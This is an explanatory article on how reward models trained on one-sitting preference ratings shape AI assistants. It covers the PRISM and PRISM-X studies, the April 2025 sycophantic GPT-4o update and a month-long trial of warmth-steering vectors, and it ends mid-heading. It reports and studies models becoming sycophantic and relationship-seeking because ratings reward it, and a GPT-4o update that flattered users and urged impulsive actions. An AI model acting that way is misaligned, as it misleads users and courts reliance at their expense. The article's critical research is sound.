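# Single-session preference data and long-term relationships with AI

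## What is single-session preference data, and what does a reward model learn from it?

Single-session preference data are ratings of AI replies, or choices between them, that a person gives during or just after one sitting with an AI system, with no record of what that person thought later. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT use these data to adjust a language model (a program that writes text by predicting what comes next) so that it produces replies people like, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Many people use the finished assistant for months, for work, advice or company, and their view of it by then may differ from the one they would have given in the first few minutes. How much this difference matters depends on what a model learns from judgements made in one sitting.

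### From a choice to a score

Suppose a person asks an assistant for help with an angry email from a colleague and sees two replies. Reply A is warm and praises how the person has handled things so far, while reply B is plain and points out a mistake. The person picks A, and the dataset gains one row with the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several sources of these choices: paid labellers using a purpose-built interface, product users who are occasionally shown two replies side by side, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single reply. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers often reduce the answer to which reply was preferred before training. Lambert adds that the chosen reply need not be good, since the person only preferred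 it to the alternative shown, and both may have been wrong.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early and detailed account of the whole procedure, from OpenAI. The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the language model to imitate and then ranked between four and nine of its replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. Most of the prompts came from customers, so the contractors were usually judging replies on a stranger's behalf and had to infer what that person wanted.

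The pairs go into a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. The link between that number and the human choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If the warm reply has a reward of 1.5 and the plain one 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks the warm one. The chance is 50% if the rewards are equal.

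Training uses the formula to infer rewards from choices. The reward model starts with arbitrary scores, and training adjusts them until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. If the model scores the warm reply 1 point higher than the plain one, the penalty is 0.31 when a rater picks the warm reply and 1.31 when a rater picks the plain one. If 73 out of 100 raters pick the warm reply, the total penalty is lowest when the difference in reward is the logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. The difference in reward is therefore the log-odds that people pick one reply over the other at the moment they choose.

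The formula uses only the difference between the two replies' rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every reply to a given prompt changes no prediction, so a reward of 1.5 has no meaning by itself and does not measure how much the reply helped anyone. A standard reward model receives the text of the prompt and the reply, but has no input for how long the person has used the assistant or what they did with the advice.

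The scores also average over much disagreement. In the OpenAI project, two labellers agreed on about 73% of pairs, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group about 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this disagreement by predicting probabilities. But pooled data of this sort can't distinguish between two people who differ from each other and one person who would have answered differently a week later.

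### From a score to a trained assistant

Next the developers train the language model itself to write replies that score well. They do not let it chase the score without limit, because the reward model is reliable only for text resembling what the labellers saw. The training objective therefore has two parts:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its replies differ from the starting model's. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

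This problem has an exact solution. Write p₀(y | x) for the probability that the starting model gives reply y to prompt x, and p(y | x) for the same probability after ideal training. Then:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Training multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) only rescales the results to add up to one. Because β is inside the exponential, its value matters a lot. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on film reviews with values from 0.05 to 5. The table shows the effect of three values in that range on a hypothetical starting model with only two possible replies, both equally likely.

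| Reward difference, A minus B | Raters who prefer A | Trained model writes A, β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 52.5% | 62.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 55.0% | 73.1% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 59.9% | 88.1% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' own split, but at β = 0.1 it nearly always acts on a preference that 62 people in 100 share. Real training only approximates this optimum, and a real model chooses among an enormous number of replies, but in general a weak penalty turns a modest preference from the first few minutes into a fixed behavior. The model keeps that behavior until someone retrains it, even if the preference would have faded or reversed by the second month.

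In the OpenAI set-up, the training environment presented a prompt, the model wrote a reply, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. Nothing a user might say or do afterwards could change the score.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the optimum to express a reply's reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. The reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that cancels in comparisons between replies to the same prompt. Developers can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

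DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, but it trains on the same data, in which each example has a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. A judgement that the rater would later have changed does the same damage with either method.

### PRISM, a dataset open to inspection

Outsiders can rarely see the data behind a commercial assistant. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. PRISM, an academic dataset, is much easier to examine. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the online work platform Prolific and collected all the data between 22 November and 22 December 2023.

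Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from an AI. They then had live conversations, ideally six: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. In each conversation, the participant typed an opening message and saw up to four replies, each from a different language model out of a pool of 21. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people would not anchor on earlier scores. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, giving two replies at each later turn, which the participant rated in the same way.

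Participants held 8,011 conversations and rated 68,371 replies, or about 46 per person. The whole task, including the survey, took 70 minutes on average. Kirk and colleagues asked people to vary the length of their conversations between two and ten turns. The average was 3.4 turns, and many people stopped after the second.

One can turn these ratings into training pairs by matching a higher-scored reply with a lower-scored one. For example, four opening replies that score 80, 62, 55 and 20 give six pairs. Each pair records only which reply was "chosen" and which was "rejected", so the 18-point gap between 80 and 62 is recorded the same way as the 60-point gap between 80 and 20.

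PRISM closely, though not perfectly, fits the description of single-session data. Two denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that knock a website offline) interrupted some participants, most of whom came back hours or days later to finish the task, but they had no occasion to reconsider the replies they had already scored. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 530 participants returned two years later for a new experiment, but the original ratings still record what people thought in late 2023, within minutes of reading the replies.

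The PRISM team acknowledge that a participant might have given the top score to a bad model, such as an offensive or contrarian one, because it was more fun to talk to for the next few turns. That preference is sincere during a paid task, but it is a poor guide to what the same person would want from an assistant at work every day. Kirk and colleagues also warn that people can prefer things that are against their own interests because they are short-sighted or lack information. They give the example of people who want humanlike AI despite evidence of harm.

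### Turns, sessions and relationships

A turn is one user message and the AI's response to it. A session is one continuous sitting of one or more turns. A relationship here means only an ongoing pattern of use, a series of sessions between which the user goes about ordinary life.

A longer conversation lets a rater notice some problems by the tenth turn, such as the AI repeating itself or forgetting what it said earlier, but it does not show how the rater will judge the conversation later. The rater has still not sent the email, heard back from the colleague, slept on the advice or gone a week without the assistant. The mood and knowledge they brought to the session also affect their ratings at turn ten much as they did at turn one. A relationship differs from a single session mostly because of the time between sessions, which a longer transcript does not include.

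Long conversations give the reward model more preceding text for each score, but all of that text still comes from one session. Lambert notes that developers normally collect a preference on only the final reply, or else on every reply, in which case one conversation becomes many training examples.

Single-session data can also come from people with long experience of an assistant. Someone who has used a product for a year may well draw on that experience when they click thumbs-up. But if the developer stores only the click, it looks the same in the training data as a first-time visitor's click, and nobody learns whether the user would still stand by it a month later.

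### What one sitting has to assume

Treating a preference from one session as valid for months rests on three assumptions. The person would rank the same two replies the same way later, they can already see what matters about a reply, and the AI does not change the preferences they use to judge it. A failure of any one is enough to cause problems. For example, a person's tastes may stay constant for years, but confident tax advice that looked excellent on the day may turn out to be wrong because they couldn't see the error when they rated it.

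The assumption researchers have criticized most often is that preferences are stable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls it the "stationarity assumption", and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that both RLHF with a separate reward model and DPO depend on it. In a talk titled *Putting the H Back in RLHF*, Hannah Rose Kirk, the lead author of PRISM, asked what happens "when we disagree with ourselves". She also questioned whether preferences are "exogenous", meaning that they come from outside the interaction with the AI.

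Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting a person's reward function depend on a cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions and can change at every step. They argue that, on one possible reading of reward modelling, developers estimate the function for the person's initial state and then train the AI to maximise the sum of that function over all later steps. The AI's behaviour on day ninety is then judged by the reward function the person had on day one, even though it may have changed since.

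This may do no harm for much of what people ask of an assistant. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which is critical of the whole approach, grants that static preferences are a reasonable assumption when an AI deals with people only over fairly short periods. Someone who wants a paragraph shortened can see at once whether the shorter version will do. A rater can judge much less when the value of a reply depends on later events. Early in their project, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text.

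Not every change over time matters for training either, because the formula uses only differences between scores. Suppose that after a month the novelty has worn off and both replies to the angry email would score 0.4 lower. The difference is still 1, so training would produce the same model. Now suppose that only the warm reply's score falls, from 1.5 to 0.2, while the plain one stays at 0.5. The difference is now −0.3, and 57% of raters would choose the plain reply. An assistant trained on the first day's choices with β = 0.1 would still almost always write the warm one. So a change in the order of replies is strong evidence of a problem with the reward model, while a fall in average satisfaction is weak evidence.

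A person's later judgement of a reply can differ from their first for four reasons. One is habituation, where a trait that pleased at first, such as praise or humour, adds less to each new reply as the person gets used to it. Another is new information, which can overturn a rating once the person has acted on the reply or learned how things turned out. The third is the AI's influence on what the person wants, which *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes can happen on purpose or as a by-product of optimisation. The fourth is noise, where someone answers differently on another day although nothing lasting has changed. Averaging over more single-session ratings reduces only the noise, and a dataset with one judgement per reply doesn't contain enough information to tell the four apart.

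## What happens to a model trained on single-session ratings?

Training a model on single-session ratings does lasting damage only if the model learns something from them that people would later regret rewarding. *PRISM-X* tests what models learn from such ratings. Kirk and colleagues trained language models on the PRISM ratings from late 2023, and in September 2025 they brought back 530 of the original 1,500 raters to judge the results. The returning raters were born in 52 countries and lived in 32. They spent an average of 52 minutes on the task and were paid £12 an hour.

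### Four models, judged blind

The generic model was Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already put through preference training. The pooled model was the same Llama after direct preference optimisation on everyone's PRISM ratings together. The personalised model had similar training, but the software also placed ten extra tokens, learned separately for each rater, in front of that person's prompts. These tokens have no meaning as words, and training adjusted them to fit the person's ratings from 2023.

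The prompted model was not trained on PRISM. Instead, it received a written description of the user, either a few demographic facts or a fuller profile that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from the person's survey answers and old conversations. Some participants got a version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and others got one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Kirk and colleagues set the penalty β at 0.5. With this value, in the idealised two-reply case, if 62% of raters prefer a reply, the model writes it 73% of the time.

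Participants had four rounds of conversation, three on the same kinds of subject as in PRISM and a new one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening message, saw four anonymous replies side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and said how much they would hypothetically pay for a week's subscription, up to $10.

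| Model | Favourite after one reply | Odds of first place after the conversation, relative to generic | Rating, relative to generic | Weekly price, relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The odds come from a formula that extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to four. Together they imply that the personalised model came first in about a third of rounds and the generic one in about a fifth. The advantage of the two fine-tuned models was about the same in every kind of conversation, including those about emotional wellbeing.

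Tailoring to the individual added little. People rated the personalised model about 1.5 points higher than the pooled model, and they did not reliably rank either one first more often. Perhaps raters mostly share the tastes that matter. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be adapting to individuals, because people who return to the same subjects give it strong hints about who they are. Some individual tastes may also have changed since 2023, which the experiment can't rule out because nobody had tested these models on the same people earlier.

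The prompted model did poorly in large part because its replies were shorter. Kirk and colleagues used small open models and did not optimise the prompts, so the result provides little evidence about the memory features of commercial assistants.

People's behavior during the conversations matched their ratings less well. The model they spoke to first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they liked best in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Training on engagement would therefore use a rather different signal from training on ratings.

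### What the training amplified

To find out why people preferred the fine-tuned models, Kirk and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, score every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits: sycophancy, relationship-seeking behaviour, specificity (concrete detail that fits the user's situation) and opinionatedness (willingness to take a clear position). They then estimated how much each trait contributed to a conversation's rating, holding the other traits and reply length constant.

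| What changed | Fine-tuned models compared with the other two | Effect on the 0–100 rating | Shift × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 per point | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 per point | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 per point | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | no reliable effect | about 0 |
| Length of replies | +297 characters per conversation | +0.64 per 100 characters | 1.9 |

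The last column is simple multiplication and only a rough guide, since the effects are correlations. Specific detail and longer replies account for about 4 of the 6 points, while sycophancy and relationship-seeking together account for a little under 2, which suggests that raters were not mainly rewarding flattery. Most users would presumably still value specificity after a year. But overall ratings combine all these traits into one number, so a reward model trained on them learns to reward the flattery along with the useful detail.

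The shifts are also modest. Even the personalised model averaged only 3.1 for sycophancy and 3.6 for relationship-seeking, towards the low end of the scale. The gap between the fine-tuned models and the generic one they started from is smaller than the table suggests, because the comparison group includes the prompted model, which scored lowest on both traits. The scores also come from a language model. Kirk and colleagues found that its scores were largely consistent across repeated runs, but that doesn't establish that human judges would agree with them.

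Length explains much of the preference. In the original PRISM study, the models had instructions to stay under 50 words, partly to stop raters from favouring long replies, but the trained models still wrote longer ones. In PRISM-X, every extra 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. Adjusting for length removed the pooled model's advantage at that stage and reduced the personalised model's odds from 1.46 to 1.14. It also reduced both models' odds in the final rankings to about 1.2, though the adjustment may be too severe for those rankings because people who like a model may talk to it for longer.

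Some of the agreeableness also built up within a conversation. Kirk and colleagues analyzed conversations in which users sent the fine-tuned models at least three messages. A one-point increase in the sycophancy score of a user's message was associated with a 0.15-point increase in the model's reply, and a more sycophantic reply was associated with a 0.06-point increase in the user's next message. Relationship-seeking followed the same pattern. These effects were small and occurred over minutes.

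Kirk and colleagues describe the risk as a cycle in which ratings favour certain traits, training amplifies them, and the amplified traits earn high ratings again. Their experiment covers one round. Training on ratings from 2023 made models more sycophantic and relationship-seeking, and raters in 2025 rewarded both traits. The researchers did not train another model on the 2025 ratings or measure whether the traits hurt anyone. A four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI and a three-week study of sycophancy come closer to measuring harm.

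### How well did the preferences last?

PRISM-X also contains the best evidence in favour of single-session data. The raters still preferred the models even though the ratings used to train them were 22 months old. If tastes in AI replies changed quickly, training on such old ratings should have helped much less.

Most participants still endorsed what they had originally asked of AI, despite having gained much more experience with it. In 2023 each of them had written a few sentences about how an AI should behave. After the conversations in 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed them their old text and asked whether it still represented their preferences. Of the 530 participants, 488 (92.0%) agreed or strongly agreed. Over the same period, the share who used language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. When the researchers sorted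 the wishes into 20 topics, only the wish for personalised guidance had become clearly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 248 people (46.8%) then edited their statement when given the chance to make it reflect their current preferences. Only 42 people had not agreed that the old text still held, so at least 206 agreed with it and then changed it. Some only tidied the wording, but others dropped a rule, added an exception or set a new limit, such as that the AI should not act as a therapist or confidant. The average edit was 121 characters, about one sentence.

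The way the question was asked probably raised the figure too. It showed people their own words and a statement that those words still represented their preferences. Agreeing was easier than disagreeing, which meant rejecting something they had written.

A bigger problem is that what people want from AI in general can differ from how they rate a particular reply. Honesty, factual accuracy and impartiality were among the topics people wrote about, yet in the same experiment more sycophantic replies got higher ratings. Someone can sincerely want an honest assistant in both years and still give the flattering reply a few extra points in both years. So even if people's wishes stay the same, training on their ratings can keep moving the model away from what they want. Stable wishes also don't show whether people would still give flattering replies extra points after a month of flattery.

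The 2025 evaluation was also a single session. The models were anonymous, their labels changed from round to round, and no participant used any of them for even a week. PRISM-X therefore compares first impressions from 2023 with first impressions from 2025. It gives good reason to think first impressions are fairly stable, at least among the third of the original raters who took part again, but almost no information about how they compare with the view of someone who has used the same assistant for months.

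### Simulated users as a shortcut

Following real people for months is slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models to simulate users instead. Kirk and colleagues tested this approach by repeating the whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details and the person's own descriptions of their values and what they wanted from an AI.

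The simulated users did well on average. They put the four models in the same overall order as the humans when they held their own conversations, but swapped the top two when they read the real participants' conversations.

The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. Kirk and colleagues measured the match between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for opposite ones. For comparison, they measured how well each person's explicit ranking matched the order implied by that person's ratings a moment earlier or later. The average tau was 0.57, and the two measures agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time, so people were not fully consistent even within a few minutes. Simulated users that read the real conversations reached a tau of 0.22 and picked the right favourite 40.1% of the time. Those that held their own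 conversations reached 0.11 and 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Simulated users also had a strong bias towards the model listed first. In their own conversations, they ranked the first-listed model best in 44.9% of rounds and the last-listed one best in 7.2%. Humans ranked the model in each position best in between 23% and 29% of rounds.

For long-term questions, the most worrying difference is how the conversations developed. The model's replies tended to become more sycophantic when a human became more flattering, but slightly less sycophantic when a simulated user did. An error in direction could grow large over hundreds of simulated sessions, and a developer might conclude that a model becomes less sycophantic with use when it actually becomes more so. Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a simple method and that more advanced simulators already exist. GPT-4o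 is also an old model now. Even so, anyone would need to check a simulation against a month of human data before using it as a replacement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The rollout finished the next day. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users complained right away about absurd flattery. One asked in jest whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version on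 28 April.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight, according to its post-mortem of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The post-mortem gives no weights, but a made-up example shows how changing them can favor flattery even when users' preferences and the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.5 points below a plain one, while the thumbs signal scores it 1 point above. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal a weight of 0.2, the flattering reply is 0.3 points behind overall. If the weight of the thumbs signal rises to 0.8, the flattering reply is 0.3 points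 ahead.

OpenAI presented this as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company thought that together they may have contributed to the problem. It reported no experiment to separate the causes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams concluded that they had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

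OpenAI's tests before the launch did not stop the sycophantic update. The company ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, and the results were good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response, which it later called "the wrong call".

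Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test were also more likely to come back to the new version every day. Retention is measured over days or weeks, yet it favoured the sycophantic model just as the ratings did. Measuring for longer may therefore not be enough to fix the problems with single-session data.

In its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This fits the idea that users enjoy flattery at first and later tire of it, but the evidence is thin. The testers who liked the update and the people who complained were probably mostly different people, and the complaints arrived within two days. A vocal group may have disliked the flattery from the first reply while the average user kept enjoying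 it. Telling these explanations apart would require ratings from the same users at different times, and OpenAI reported none in either of its two statements.

### What OpenAI changed

In the first statement, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the post-mortem, it also committed to testing models for sycophancy before release and treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would give expert testers more say and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

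Three months later, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It did not describe these measures. The post also says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. This inference needs more support, because people had also returned more often to the model that OpenAI withdrew in April.

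The published results mostly concern sycophancy itself. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its technical report, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, lists a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. By October, OpenAI had also built tests for emotional reliance on the AI, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Its pre-release checks had not yet included such work in May. These tests help guard against faults that OpenAI already knows about. But they don't measure what users think, some months later, of the advice they received, and they are unlikely to reveal a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

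The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI restored in April was among those that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic, so users had months to get used to an agreeable model. When GPT-5 replaced it, some complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

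When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people, some of whom protested against the decision. These users suggest that not everyone tires of an agreeable AI. They are much weaker evidence about the typical user, because anyone who had tired of GPT-4o had already had months to switch.

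## Do people's ratings of a warm, sociable AI hold up over a month?

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a trial that collected the repeated ratings missing in the case of GPT-4o. Between April and June 2025, about 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation. The researchers randomly varied how strongly the AI behaved like a social companion. People found the sociable versions much more engaging at first, but this advantage shrank by more than half over the month, though it did not disappear.

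### How a steering vector sets the dose

The AI was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger relative of the small open model that PRISM-X used. Kirk and colleagues made it friendly with a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations while it runs. Telling the model to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can override such instructions in conversation.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the software adds to the activations at one layer:

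new activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the vector and λ (lambda) is the dose. At λ = 1 the software adds one copy of the vector, at λ = −1 it subtracts one, and at λ = 0 the model behaves as usual.

To find a suitable v, the researchers had three language models write thousands of test cases. Each case contained a relationship-seeking reply, with features such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience or signs of personal investment in the user, and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. The training method was a variant of direct preference optimisation that leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts only the vector. At each step the software draws a random number d, either +1 or −1, adds d × v to the activations and computes this penalty:

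penalty = −log σ(d × β × [s(warm reply) − s(cold reply)])

σ is the logistic function, and s is the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability with the vector applied and its probability without it. The penalty falls if adding the vector (d = +1) makes the warm reply more likely relative to the cold one, or if subtracting it (d = −1) makes the warm reply relatively less likely. One vector can therefore make the model warmer or colder, and intermediate values of λ give intermediate doses.

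Before the main trials, 297 people rated conversations at different doses. The models seemed more relationship-seeking as λ rose, in an almost linear relationship, with little loss of coherence. The dose was hard to override. When simulated users demanded mid-conversation that the model act like a close friend or like a tool, its relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models that relied on written instructions dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points.

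The vector increased sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The main trials used λ values between −1 and 1, but their warmer models were presumably more sycophantic too. If people tired of these models, they may have tired of the warmth, the flattery or both.

Kirk and colleagues placed commercial products on the λ scale by having GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Scores for relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about 0.95 points a year on a scale of 1 to 10. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about λ = 0.28, which is a little warmer than ordinary Llama.

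### One AI for four weeks

The main trial enrolled 2,028 people through Prolific, chosen to match the UK population on age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation with the AI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for the whole month, with roughly 400 people at each. They also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their emotions and personal lives with the AI, and half to debate UK policy proposals, which the AI argued for.

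The third feature assigned at random was memory. For half the participants, GPT-4o summarised earlier conversations and the software gave these summaries to Llama. These participants scored the AI's apparent memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 in the group without it. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the AI.

Each conversation lasted 5 to 10 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 on three sliders, from "dislike" to "like", "boring" to "engaging" and "unhelpful" to "helpful". On Fridays they also answered questions about their attachment to it. They earned £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing weeks, and could miss one session a week.

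A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session of 30 to 40 minutes with the AI and surveyed them again about a month later. Kirk and colleagues recruited them from the same pool and randomised dose, subject and memory in the same way. But they did not randomly decide who joined which trial, so differences between the two groups may have causes other than the amount of use. (Kirk and colleagues first gave the combined total as 3,532 participants; a later version of the preprint has 3,534.)

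### The lead in engagingness

Most of the results compare the two sociable doses (0.5 and 1) with the two distant ones (−0.5 and −1). Averaged over the month, people rated the sociable models 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable. The lead in engagingness fell by 62%, from 11 points in the first session to 4 points by the twentieth.

Ratings of how engaging the models were fell by 0.17 points a session for the sociable models and rose by 0.19 for the distant ones. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the last, that is a fall of about 3.2 points and a rise of about 3.6, so slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap came from higher ratings of the distant models.

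Kirk and colleagues attribute the sociable models' decline to habituation. Another possible explanation is a novelty effect, the extra appeal of something new. Ratings of the distant models rose, though they should have fallen too if the novelty of chatting to any AI had worn off, so whatever wore off was specific to the sociable style. Perhaps the jokes and confidences became predictable, or people who had found a formal AI off-putting learned what it was good for. The ratings alone can't separate these explanations. A long break would have helped, because a response that fades through habituation usually recovers after a rest, but participants had only weekends off.

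People rated the sociable models 0.2 points more helpful than the distant ones, a difference well within the margin of error, and this gap stayed stable throughout the month. Although people came to enjoy the sociable models less, they evidently did not become harsher judges of them in general.

The subject of conversation also affected how ratings changed over the month. At the first session, people who discussed their emotions rated the AI 2.6 points more engaging than those who debated policy did. This advantage shrank by 0.22 points a session, which puts emotional conversations about 1.6 points behind by the twentieth. Their helpfulness ratings also fell relative to those of policy debates, by 0.28 points a session, and averaged 4.3 points lower over the month. The reversal in engagement would not cause errors in a standard reward model, because such a model is never used to choose between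 conversations on different topics.

### Why more warmth was not always better

Engagement and attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, as did people's sense that the AI was more like a friend than a tool and their wish for AI companionship in future. Ratings were lower for the warmest model (λ = 1), which displayed more emotion and claimed more human experiences.

The earlier tests with 297 people suggest that garbled replies were not the reason, since replies at the warmest setting were still coherent. Kirk and colleagues compare the result to the "uncanny valley", the theory that robots become disturbing when they look almost human. An AI that talks about its childhood may put people off because they know it never had one.

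The trial tested only five doses, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5. Either way, the typical commercial assistant in 2025, at 0.28, was already close to the warmth that people in the trial found most engaging.

### Does a first rating overstate later approval?

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences "systematically overestimate people's long-term approval" of relationship-seeking behaviour. The data support this for the size of the lead. A developer who measured engagingness only in the first session would have found a lead more than two and a half times as large as the one after four weeks.

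However, the sociable models were still more engaging on average at the twentieth session, so a developer choosing between the two groups on engagement would have made the same choice on the first day and the last. A reward model trained on the later ratings would still give sociable replies higher scores, though by a smaller margin.

The analysis gives little support for predicting ratings beyond the study, because the statistical model fitted straight lines to them. If the two lines continued at the same rates, the lead would vanish after about 12 more sessions, in the seventh week. But if people get used to a style within a few weeks and their ratings then level off, the remaining 4 points could last for years.

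The contrast was also wider than most choices developers face. The distant models were colder than ordinary Llama, while the typical commercial model of 2025 was warmer. On average, the sociable and distant doses were 1.5 units of λ apart, and the gap between their ratings narrowed by almost 7 points. Under the analysis's assumption that the change over time is proportional to the dose, the gap between a typical model at λ = 0.28 and one at λ = 0.5 would shift by only about 1 point over the month.

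Another difficulty is that each participant used only one version of the AI, whereas preference data for training usually come from side-by-side comparisons. After four weeks with a warm AI, someone may rate it lower because they have got used to its warmth, yet still be disappointed if a colder model replaces it. A falling rating shows that the experience has become less enjoyable, but not which model the person would choose if offered both. Kirk and colleagues could have tested this by letting everyone try the alternatives at the end of the month.

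In a commercial product, bored users leave, and the ratings of those who remain can be higher than the product deserves. The trial paid people to attend, and 91% of those who started reached the final session, with a similar dropout rate at every dose, so the decline is unlikely to result from changes in who was answering. But participants talked to the AI on a fixed schedule, about subjects from a menu. Ordinary users talk to an AI when they feel like it, so they may get bored more slowly, or they may use it for hours a day and get bored sooner.

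The lack of random assignment between the two trials weakens some of the evidence about attachment. It does not weaken the result on engagingness, because the fall from 11 points to 4 comes entirely from the main trial, which randomised the dose.

### Liking less, wanting more

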